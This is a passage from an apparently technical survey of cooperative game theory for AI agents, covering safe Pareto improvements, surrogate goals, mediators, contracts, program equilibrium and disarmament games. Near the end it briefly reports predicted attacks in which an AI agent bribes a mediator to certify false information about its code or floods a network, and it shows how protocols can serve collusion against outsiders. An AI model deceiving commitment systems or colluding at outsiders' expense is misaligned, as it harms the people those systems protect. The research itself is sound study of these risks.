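The token game has a lower total than the even split when both drivers write "dare" and the same total otherwise, but it never leaves either driver worse off. A driver who is 95% sure of winning values the token game at 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 2 = 4.65, more than the 4.3 it expects from the original game. The other driver can think the same about its own chances, so both can sign the agreement even though their beliefs are incompatible.

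A fee for running the protocol can break this guarantee. A driver who would have won gets 5 either way, so even a small fee leaves it worse off. With a different token game, which adds 1 to every payoff, each driver could pay a fee of up to 1 without ending up worse off. This game is better than the first for a confident driver, but slightly worse for drivers who mix as in the mixed equilibrium, because they would average 3.67 instead of 3.83. Agents may therefore disagree about which SPI to adopt, as a later section discusses.

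Enforcement is a more serious worry, because the commitment has to hold even when everybody who made it wants to be released. Once both drivers have written "dare", both would prefer to cancel the lottery. If they expect to cancel it, the lottery no longer deters them from writing "dare".

Not every token game needs payments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each may claim all of it or just the disputed part, by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is dominated because of the international outrage it would cause. But if one country did so with its navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1 respectively, the highest total in the game. The countries can agree to a lottery that picks this outcome with probability 2/3 and its mirror image with probability 1/3. This gives them 5 and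 2 on average, where the default would have given 5 and 0. In general, the protocol converts a default payoff of $v$ into an average payoff of $0.6v + 2$.

### Delegates and surrogate goals

Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme uses delegates instead of tokens. Suppose two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to send its army. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to choose only between sending an unarmed leader to claim the desert and staying away, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same incentives as before, but if both press the claim, the two leaders quarrel and neither country is harmed. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against the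 other's unarmed leader.

This scheme prevents all the damage that the token game for Chicken only reduces, but it is harder to verify, because each country has to be sure that the other's commission really dreads a clash of leaders. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prefer promises about observable actions because they are easier to verify and because players can then play the new game themselves.

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). Suppose an extortionist threatens to wipe a hospital's records unless the hospital pays. The hospital could build a negotiating agent that cares as much about the deletion of a worthless file as about the records, and that gives in as often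 to threats against the file. The extortionist loses nothing by threatening the file instead, and if the talks fail, the hospital loses only the file. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) contrasts this with a commitment never to give in, which would harm the other side, and stresses that the new goal has to be credible.

The extortionist still needs a reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead of the original one. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), suggests making the surrogate threat slightly easier to carry out than an equally effective threat against the original goal. But *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that a surrogate goal worsens the target's bargaining position if the threatener would rather carry out the surrogate threat than the original one. The difference in ease must therefore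 be small, and even then the result is only approximately an SPI.

DiGiovanni also describes a version for agents that might go to war. They bargain as they would have anyway, but if the talks fail, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. He mentions single combat between champions as one historical precedent.

### When safe improvements exist

Whether a game has an SPI depends on what the players can commit to. In token games, an isomorphism converts each player's payoffs by a linear formula. If an outcome in the reduced game is Pareto optimal, the formula must leave both players' payoffs in it unchanged, because neither can rise without the other falling. A linear formula that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged. In ordinary Chicken, the outcomes worth (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both optimal, which fixes 1 and 5 for each driver,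 so the crash must also stay at −9.

In two-player games without payments, a token game SPI can't exist if the reduced game contains two different Pareto optimal payoff pairs, and always exists if the reduced game contains none. If there is exactly one, the answer depends mainly on whether that pair gives a player its highest or lowest payoff in the reduced game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend these results in their 2026 paper by allowing players to make more kinds of commitments. The least intuitive is money burning, in which players promise to destroy some of their own payoff. In one of their games, an outcome pays the players 4 and 0. Any SPI has to raise the first player's 4 while keeping the second player at 0, because another outcome determines the second player's formula. No available outcome does that, but the players can use one that pays 5 each if the second player promises to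 burn its 5. Burning helps only if the reduced game contains at most one Pareto optimal payoff pair. If there is one, it must be the best result for a player who also has some other possible payoff. In two-player games that have no ordinary token game SPI, burning can benefit only one of the players.

Payments between players do much more, because they allow players to divide an outcome's total in any way. An outcome therefore restricts the formula only if it has the highest total in the whole game. An SPI exists if no outcome in the reduced game reaches that total. If some do, an SPI requires that one player get the same payoff in all of them, and that this payoff be either the best or the worst of several possible for that player in the reduced game. Chicken with Concede meets the first condition, since only a dominated action produces the highest total, 8 points.

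Ordinary Chicken has no SPI with payments because (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) tie for the highest total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld break the tie by raising the row driver's payoff for winning from 5 to 6, which makes (6, 1) the only outcome with the highest total. An SPI then exists, although no action is dominated. It changes each of the row driver's payoffs $v$ to $0.8v + 1.2$ and leaves the column driver's unchanged. For example, the outcome in which the column driver wins changes from (1, 5) to (2, 5), because the drivers play (6, 1) instead and the row driver pays the column driver 4. All the gains go to the row driver, and no SPI with payments can share them more evenly.

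Selling a security to an outsider works in ordinary Chicken too. The drivers write their words as before, but they always play an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the security's holder any surplus over what their words would have earned them. If both write "dare", for example, they both swerve, collect 3 each and pay the holder 12 each. Each driver ends up with −9, just as in a crash, but the holder receives 24. For any other pair of words the security pays nothing. If each driver independently writes "dare" one time in six, the security is worth $24 \times \frac{1}{36} = \frac{2}{3}$ on average. A buyer who pays that price leaves each driver 1/3 better off whatever happens, which raises their average payoff from 2.67 to 3 and their total to 6, the most that Chicken can provide.

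The scheme is safe only if the sale doesn't affect how the drivers play. They mustn't make other commitments before selling, or they could raise the price by promising to be reckless. The buyer mustn't be able to influence them. They mustn't learn the price until after they play, because a high price would reveal that somebody expects a clash. The buyer is making a bet. If no outsider will bet, two groups with separate disputes can swap securities, so that each collects whenever the other's dispute goes badly.

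Under mild assumptions about the buyer's beliefs, this kind of SPI exists unless every outcome in the reduced game has the same total payoff and no deleted outcome has a higher total. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer payoffs without loss or limit. A driver who doesn't have 12 to pay can't sign the contract. The holder of the security also profits from conflict, which gives a holder who could provoke conflict a dangerous incentive to do so.

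### How often they help in random games

To compare kinds of commitment, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions, 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, deleted strictly dominated actions, and checked whether each type of SPI existed. They also measured how much the best one would add to the players' combined payoff if every outcome in the reduced game were equally likely. They left out securities, which theory already covers.

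The table combines the results for all sizes. A "single agreement" is a promise to accept one fixed result, possibly a lottery, that is at least as good for everyone as anything in the reduced game. The gains are averages over all games, including those without an SPI. For comparison, a randomly chosen outcome has an average total of 1.

| Type of commitment | SPI exists | Both players can gain | Average gain in total |
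|---|---|---|---|
| Single agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Single agreement with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Delegates with changed goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Delegates with changed goals, plus payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

With payments, token games offer an SPI in nearly half of all games and about three times the gain of any other method, but most of that lead comes from one-sided improvements like the one in the modified Chicken. In 33% of all games, a token game with payments can benefit only one player, and the other has nothing to gain by signing. Both players can gain in only 13.3% of games, just ahead of the share for delegates with payments. The player who benefits could offer the other a fee for signing, but paying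 it in advance would break the guarantee, because the payer would be worse off in any outcome that the token game leaves unchanged.

An SPI can also exist and be nearly worthless. Raising the row driver's prize for winning Chicken from 5 to 5.01 would break the tie, so an SPI with payments would exist, but it would improve the row driver's payoff in a crash only from −9 to about −8.97. Independent random payoffs almost never tie, but payoffs in real disputes may nearly tie, for instance when rivals compete for a prize they value about equally. The 46.3% therefore measures only how often an SPI exists under one distribution of games, not how much the players gain from it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a similar pattern with normally distributed payoffs, but they still drew each payoff independently.

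The results also depend on how much the players assume about each other's rationality. An action may be worse than some mixture of other actions without being worse than any single one of them. Deleting such actions too raises the share of games with an SPI from 46.3% to 51.6% for token games with payments, and from 10.6% to 16.4% with money burning, but the guarantee fails if a player would have used one of the deleted actions.

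### Do agents play isomorphic games alike?

The assumption of isomorphic play matters more than the deletion of dominated actions, and it is easier to doubt. People choose between strategically interchangeable options, such as left and right, by labels, habits and focal points, which an isomorphism ignores. A driver may also find it easier to write "dare" than to press the accelerator. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that an isomorphism preserves the equilibria, the dominance relations and the rest of the game's strategic structure, so players should plausibly behave the same way in both games. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the assumption very weak. That seems fair for agents that respond only to payoffs, since the payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about. For people and language models it is an empirical claim, and the random-game experiment doesn't test it because nobody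 plays the games.

We can calculate how wrong the assumption can be before the protocol does harm. If both drivers write "dare" with probability $x$, each averages $4 - 6x^2$ in the token game for Chicken with Concede. By default they dare one time in six and average 2.67, so the token game leaves them worse off on average only if it makes them dare more than 47% of the time. The security has a much smaller margin for error. If the drivers sell it for 2/3 and then play more boldly than the buyer expected, they lose from the deal once $x$ exceeds 24%. In both cases, the guarantee no longer holds once the assumption fails, even if the drivers still gain on average.

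Agents might also change their behaviour before they reach the token game. If a country knows that its commission will send only unarmed leaders, it can appoint more stubborn commissioners, because their stubbornness would do less harm. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If the other country foresees this, it may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld as acknowledging that it would be a problem if people who planned to use surrogate goals made other decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train their AI systems.

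DiGiovanni sets out two conditions that might reassure the other side. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands as if the other side had refused the SPI. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. An agent can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% of a disputed resource whether or not the other side takes part, but only because it expected the protocol to soften any conflict. Had it known that the other side would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. Which condition agents should insist on is an open question.

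One way to satisfy them is to leave the decisions to somebody who still has something to lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the countries could pay their commissions according to the modified game, so that the commissioners lose as much from a clash of leaders as they would have from a war. DiGiovanni similarly points out that an agent has a stake in the threats its demands may provoke if it adopts a surrogate goal before setting those demands. Neither measure stops a country from choosing tougher commissioners. The assumption is therefore safest for a one-off dispute in which the negotiators are already in place, and weakest for a protocol that everybody knows about years ahead, as would be the case with a successful metaprotocol.

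Oesterheld has raised another difficulty, which he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. An SPI is better than playing the original game, but agents may have other options. A row driver who can visibly throw away the steering wheel might expect to get 5 by doing so, and would then see no reason to risk getting 3 or −2 in the token game. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to close this gap in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). They look for improvements on whatever programs the players would have submitted, including aggressive ones. In their scheme, called renegotiation, each program makes its usual demands, and if these lead to an inefficient outcome, the programs replace it with one that both players prefer. This makes hard bargaining less destructive without requiring anyone to give it up. However, DiGiovanni says that the case for each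 agent to take part depends on further assumptions, including that agents don't expect others to bargain harder against participants.

### Whose value counts

All three standards depend on whose payoffs count. The formal definition of an SPI includes only the players' payoffs, so a protocol can satisfy it while harming outsiders.

Ann and Ben could use such a protocol against the owner of the machine. Before the auction, they agree that Ben will bid nothing and Ann will pay him 3. Ann gets the machine for free and ends up 7 better off after paying Ben, who gains 3. In an honest auction, Ann would have gained 3 and Ben nothing, so both bidders do better under the agreement, while the owner loses 7. Even the total-welfare standard doesn't count this as harm, because the total is 10 in both cases.

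Price-fixing can reduce the total as well. Suppose two sellers can make an item for 1. Three customers value it at 4 and a fourth values it at 2. If competition holds the price at 2, all four buy, the sellers earn a combined profit of 4, and the customers gain 6. If the sellers agree on a price of 4, only three customers buy. The sellers earn 9 and the customers gain nothing, so the total falls from 10 to 9. For the sellers, competing was a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agreement solved it. A protocol that reduces the harm its participants suffer from conflict benefits the public when it prevents a war, but hurts customers when it ends a price war.

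Generality makes this problem worse, because a metaprotocol that accepts any game will accept a cartel's game, whereas a single-purpose protocol such as a traffic light can't help anyone fix prices. One remedy is to include the affected outsiders as players who have no actions, so that the protocol must leave them no worse off. If the owner is included, Ann and Ben's deal is no longer a Pareto improvement. Neither is any other change to the honest auction, which already gives the machine to the person who values it most. But a protocol can protect only the outsiders whom somebody has listed and whose losses somebody has estimated, and the members of a cartel have an incentive to leave their customers off the list.

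## Commitment protocols that work in almost any game

Few games allow a safe Pareto improvement that benefits both sides. But several known protocols provide a weaker guarantee, which is that some outcome that is better for everybody becomes an equilibrium. They work in nearly any game where there is something to gain, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each protocol depends on something outside the game, such as future interactions between the players, a trusted third party, a court, or access to the other side's code.

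### Repetition and reputation

Players who expect to meet again can punish each other. Suppose two prisoners play the same dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability $\delta$ that they play another. Both follow a "grim trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until somebody defects and defecting forever after. A prisoner who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, while one who defects gets 4 once and 1 from then on. Cooperating is the better choice if

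$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 1/3. The two agents that choose a service quality from 0 to 7 need even less of a future. An agent that undercuts from 7 to 6 gets 10 instead of 9 for one round, but then both get 2 per round, so a $\delta$ of 1/8 is enough.

Game theorists call the general result a folk theorem because they knew it long before anyone published it. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) states informally that an infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every feasible set of payoffs in which all players get more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can get when the others act to minimize its payoff, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A set of payoffs is feasible if some outcome, or some lottery over outcomes, produces it, and individually rational if it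 gives every player at least its minimax payoff.

The players mustn't know which round will be the last. If they did, both would defect in it, since no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Repetition also can't help with one-off decisions, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as the example. Even when players will interact again, cooperation can be brittle. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions in the model change gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation drops suddenly from everybody to nobody.

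Reputation extends the threat to agents who rarely meet the same partner twice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that labels every agent "good" at the start. An agent becomes "bad" only if it fails to cooperate when all its partners are good. Everybody cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. To tell a partner who cheated from one who punished a cheat, an agent needs the records of its partner's past partners, and of their partners too. The rule therefore fails in anonymous markets, and wherever an agent can escape a bad reputation by changing its name.

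### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that agents may ask to move for them, and that acts according to who else has asked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both prisoners if both delegate, and defect for a prisoner who delegates alone. This adds an action to the game:

| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
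| **Cooperate** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both prisoners delegate, neither can gain by withdrawing. Delegating is also never worse than defecting, since its payoff is 2 higher if the other prisoner delegates and the same otherwise. A similar mediator makes the Stag Hunt safe by hunting stag only if both hunters delegate, so a hunter who delegates alone gets 0 instead of −1.2.

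The mediator must keep to its announced rule, know which players have delegated to it, and be able to make moves for those players. A navigation system can choose routes for the drivers who follow it, but no mediator can cast someone's vote in a secret ballot or exert effort for them.

A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose the prisoners agree that anyone who cooperates collects 2 from the other:

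| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other prisoner does, and when both cooperate the payments cancel out.

Payments can also help in games where repetition and mediators can't. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, one player can either keep a payoff of 1 or give it up so that the other player gets 10. No outcome gives the first player more than 1, so no threat or promise about future moves can persuade it to give up the 1. If the other player pays it 5 for doing so, both end up with 5.

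Contracts require enforcement and something that both sides value enough to serve as payment. An heirloom may not qualify, because it may be worth much more to its owner than to the recipient. Whether contracts work also depends on how players sign them. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie that players still won't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can promise payments without the other's consent. Later designs therefore require players to accept a contract before it takes effect. Some designs also eliminate wasteful equilibria but may divide the gains very unequally.

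### One theorem for four devices

Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem that covers repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Let $s^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of a game and $a$ an outcome that every player strictly prefers:

$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*) \text{ for every player } i$$

With a mediator or contracts, the players can then get the payoffs of $a$ in a subgame perfect equilibrium. With repetition or reputation, they can do so if $\delta$ is high enough. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no player would want to change its strategy at any point in the game, even after somebody has deviated, so it can't rely on threats that nobody would carry out.

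The proofs all use a version of the grim trigger. Everybody plays their part in $a$, and if anybody deviates, everybody plays $s^*$. Since $s^*$ is an equilibrium, no player gains by abandoning the punishment. With repetition, a player gains at most some amount $M$ by deviating and then loses $u_i(a) - u_i(s^*)$ in every later round, so it stays in line if

$$M \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\bigl(u_i(a) - u_i(s^*)\bigr)$$

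The mediator plays $a$ if everybody delegates, and otherwise plays $s^*$ for those who delegated. The contract makes every other player pay $M$ to anyone who plays their part in $a$, with $M$ larger than any possible gain from deviating. In the mediator and contract versions, players also propose and vote on what to adopt, and in the equilibrium they all propose and approve the same thing.

The condition on $a$ admits more games than it might seem to. Chicken qualifies through its mixed equilibrium, because 2.67 each is less than the 3 each that the drivers get when both swerve. The condition excludes the 27 harmonious two-by-two games, where there is nothing to gain, and also the game with the payment of 5, where a contract does help. It also excludes a game from Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*:

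| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium gives each player 2. No single outcome is better than this for both players. A coin toss to decide who relinquishes would give each player 5 on average, but the theorem covers only single outcomes, not lotteries over them.

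### Conditional commitments

Kalai and colleagues show that players can reach even the coin toss in a single play, if they can make commitments that depend on each other's. Such commitments easily become circular. Suppose two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting move.

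One example is a divorcing couple in a Prisoner's Dilemma who can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by switching to a tough one.

Their folk theorem holds for every two-player game with finitely many actions. Each such game has a set of voluntary commitments that lets the players achieve, in a Nash equilibrium, the payoffs of any individually rational lottery over outcomes. "Voluntary" means that each player can still play the original game without committing, and that the other player's commitment can't react to the move the uncommitted player makes.

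The proof constructs the commitments explicitly. Each player submits three things:

- a plan $x_i$, which is a lottery over outcomes (or a blank, to opt out)
- a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1
- a fallback action $s_i$

If the plans match, the protocol adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ or either is blank, both players use their fallback actions.

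In the fighting game, both players could submit the coin toss as their plan, with remainders below 0.5 meaning that the row player fights and the column player relinquishes. If they submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so the row player fights. Neither player can rig the draw, because if the other's number is uniformly random, the remainder is too, whatever number the player submits. A player that submits a different plan or a blank will face the other's fallback action. In equilibrium, each player chooses its fallback to hold the other to its minimax payoff, drawing it at random if necessary. Here the fallback is to fight, which gives the deviator at most 2 instead of the average of 5 it could have had. The same argument works for any plan that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs.

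Without the joint lottery, the players would do much worse. If they fought independently with the same probability, they could get at most 3.125 each, by fighting with probability 5/8. Kalai and colleagues say that the technique extends to more than two players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate the punishment. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the idea to players with private information, who can also reveal that information conditionally.

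These protocols require commitments that are binding and open to inspection. If players can secretly tell their lawyers to ignore the official instructions, they are still playing the original game.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software could make this kind of inspection possible. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by replacing only their own. In Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld suggests that a charity could take part in such a game by publishing the code that manages its donations.

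The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium.

It is also very fragile. Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space in one program would break it. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" where the other player wrote "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Two players who both want to cooperate would then get 1 each. Players can solve this problem for a short program by talking beforehand, but AI systems that manage different charities may need different code to do their jobs.

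Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). With a small probability $\epsilon$, say 1%, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other player's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies that program's move. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 1% chance of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain is certain to end eventually, after 100 programs on average. The earlier programs then copy that cooperation, so both players cooperate and get 3.

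Now suppose one player submits a program that always defects. The simulating program cooperates 1% of the time, and in the other 99% it sees the opponent defect and does the same. The defector's average payoff is

$$0.01 \times 4 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.03$$

when it could have had 3 by cooperating. Partial defection doesn't pay either. An opponent that cooperates with probability $q$ gets

$$1 + 3\epsilon + (2 - 3\epsilon)\,q$$

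on average, which rises with $q$ as long as $\epsilon$ is below 2/3. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same limit for the equilibrium. A larger $\epsilon$ saves computation but weakens the deterrent. At 50%, the chain has only two programs on average, but a defector gets 2.5.

The simulating program responds to what the other program does, so spacing and wording don't matter. Another program cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though neither seems able to cooperate until the other does. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it has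 a proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By the theorem, the proof therefore exists. Oesterheld shows that, with suitable settings, simulating programs and several proof-based ones cooperate with each other, whereas the program that checks for copies defects against all of them.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation only requires running the network, but with three or more players it may never end. If each program simulates two others 99% of the time, it starts 1.98 new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always work either, because a program that sees an opponent defect can't tell whether that opponent is cheating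 or punishing a third player.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each program removes numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it on, so the simulations eventually stop. With shared randomness, these programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, simulating programs can't achieve everything that programs in general can.

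Every version requires transparency, and the published code must be the code that runs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full transparency a strong assumption. Outsiders can often only query a deployed model, or may know little more than which company made it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, where programs received partial information about each other, more information made more cooperation sustainable.

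### Disarmament in steps

Players who can't make conditional commitments may still be able to give up options one at a time. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has an extra action called Painful:

| | Cooperate | Painful | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0.1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

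The row player first gives up Defect. If the players stopped there, the column player would defect, the row player would respond with Painful, and each would get 0.5. The column player therefore prefers to give up Defect too. Cooperating is then the best action for both, and each gets 3.

Without Painful, the plan fails because once the row player has given up Defect, the column player can stop disarming and get a payoff of 4. Deng and Conitzer solve this problem by letting players limit how often they may defect. The players take turns lowering their limits, and after each step a random draw decides whether disarmament ends. Neither player knows when it is taking the last step, so the reasoning that undermines cooperation in games with a known last round doesn't apply.

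For example, suppose each player halves its maximum probability of defecting at every turn, and the process has a 10% chance of ending after each turn. The player who moves first can expect a payoff of about 2.43 and the other about 2.76, compared with 1 each if they don't disarm. With the same 10% chance of ending, if a player cuts its limit to less than 37% of the previous level, the other will prefer to stop and exploit it. As the chance of ending approaches zero, both players' payoffs approach 3.

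With limits of this kind, a folk theorem holds for two-player games, meaning that players can reach any feasible payoffs that exceed what each could guarantee alone. Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games With Resource*, prove a similar result for players who give up fractions of their resources. Finding a suitable sequence of steps can be computationally hard, though, and each step must be verifiable and irreversible. A country can show inspectors that it has dismantled a missile, but it is harder to show that it will defect at most a quarter of the time. Conitzer and Oesterheld think such limits may suit AI agents better, because the agents' designers could take turns committing to lines of code that rule out certain probabilities.

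### Good equilibria among bad ones

These theorems show that good equilibria exist, but not that players will reach them. The original game's equilibria usually survive. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium without randomisation in the original game is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four devices in the social dilemmas they study.

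The devices also create new equilibria, many of them bad. The minimax payoff in Chicken is 1, so by the folk theorem for conditional commitments, one equilibrium is a plan to crash on purpose one time in six and swerve otherwise, which gives each driver an average of 1. A driver who refuses the plan gets no more than 1, because the other's fallback is to dare. The Prisoner's Dilemma, which had a single equilibrium, now has infinitely many. In one of them, a lottery gives one prisoner an average of 1 and the other 3.67. The prisoners no longer face the original dilemma, but they now have a conflict over which of many agreements to make, much like the conflict in Chicken.

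Kalai and colleagues recognise the problem. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where nothing happens unless both sign the same one. They expect that the two would probably choose the same contract if they could talk first. This is plausible when both like the same contract best, but otherwise they would have to bargain over which one to sign.

Still, some bad equilibria are less worrying than others. An agent that delegates to the mediator in the unifying theorem does at least as well as it would by playing its part in the old equilibrium directly, whatever the others do. Universal refusal to delegate is still an equilibrium, but nobody has a good reason to stay in it. With other devices, an agent can lose by cooperating alone. A prisoner who tries the grim trigger against a constant defector loses 1 point in the first round, while the program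 that cooperates 1% of the time loses only 0.01. Mediators and signed contracts therefore deal fairly well with the fear that others won't cooperate, but players must still agree on which mediator or contract to use.

They must also recognise the good equilibrium. Tewolde stresses in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that proving one exists doesn't show whether a language model will recognise it, select it or carry it out correctly. In the *CoopEval* experiments, the four devices had very different success rates.

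### Attacks on deployed commitment devices

Everything so far has assumed that somebody with no stake in the game enforces the commitments. Blockchains are a demanding test of this assumption, because people already use them to make binding commitments involving large sums. A smart contract is a program that a network of computers runs as written, so the parties don't have to trust each other or a court. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how such systems have worked under real incentives.

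The main weakness is the block producer, which decides which transactions enter the blockchain and in what order. It is in effect a mediator with its own interests. It can see other people's transactions before they become final, simulate the results, and insert its own transaction just before a profitable one (front-running) or just after it (back-running).

A mediator that runs an auction can cheat in a similar way by adding a fake bid. Binding commitments don't prevent this if the party that carries them out can read them early and add its own. In Ann and Ben's auction, an owner who sees bids of 10 and 7 could add a bid of 9.99. Ann would still win, but she would pay 9.99 instead of 7, and her gain would fall from 3 to 0.01. The auction still follows its rules, but it is no longer incentive compatible, because Ann would have done better to bid less than the machine is worth to her.

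Most deployed systems watch for cheating and punish it afterwards, rather than proving that every step is correct. Sun and colleagues warn that this fails when a rare opportunity is worth far more than usual, and mention a $20 million loss from an exploit of this kind. The contract in the unifying theorem has the same weakness, because the payment $M$ must exceed the largest possible gain from deviating. If that gain is occasionally enormous, the players may not have enough money to make the threat credible. Cryptographic proofs of correct behaviour would avoid the problem, but in 2023 they made running a model the size of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, 10 to 20 times slower.

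Sun and colleagues also predict attacks on AI agents that use such devices. An agent could bribe a mediator to certify false information about its code, or flood the network so that other agents' commitments don't arrive. These predictions are extrapolations, but the attacks observed so far come mostly from financial trading, where the order of transactions is worth a lot of money. A go-between has less to exploit when two countries exchange public commitments.

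Cryptography can remove some of the mediator's advantage. If Ann and Ben submit sealed bids and open them only after bidding closes, the owner can't place a fake bid just below Ann's. But the owner could submit several sealed fakes and open only the most profitable one. The protocol therefore also needs a penalty for leaving a bid unopened that is larger than anything the owner could gain.

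## How private information limits general protocols

The commitment devices in the previous section let players reach good outcomes when they know each other's payoffs, but often they don't know them. Only Ben knows what the machine is worth to him, and he may have a reason to lie about it if his answer affects who gets the machine or who pays. Economists call such private information an agent's type. A protocol that depends on agents' types has to give agents an incentive to report them honestly.

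Incentive compatibility is harder to achieve for larger problem classes. For each preference an agent might have and each false one it might report, the agent must not gain by lying. Allowing more preferences adds to these conditions without removing any. A protocol that is incentive compatible for a large class is therefore also incentive compatible for any smaller class within it, but one that works for the smaller class may fail for the larger.

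Suppose three colleagues can set an office thermostat to 18, 20 or 23 degrees. Each names a favourite, and the middle answer wins. If the favourites are 18, 20 and 23, the colleague who wants 23 gets 20, and could change the result only by naming 18, which would lower it further. Honesty is always best as long as nobody ranks 20 last, a condition that four of the six possible rankings meet. But suppose the third colleague likes 23 best, 18 second and 20 least, perhaps because the fan rattles at 20. This colleague can name 18 and get their second choice instead of their last, so allowing even this one extra ranking means honesty is no longer always best.

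### Decisions without money

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, mentioned in the first section, shows that a better voting rule would not solve the thermostat problem. If at least three outcomes can win and agents may rank them in any order, the only deterministic rule under which honesty is always an agent's best choice is a dictatorship, in which the same agent's favourite always wins. The theorem's assumption about scope is that agents may have any ranking, and the median rule avoids the theorem's conclusion only when some rankings never occur.

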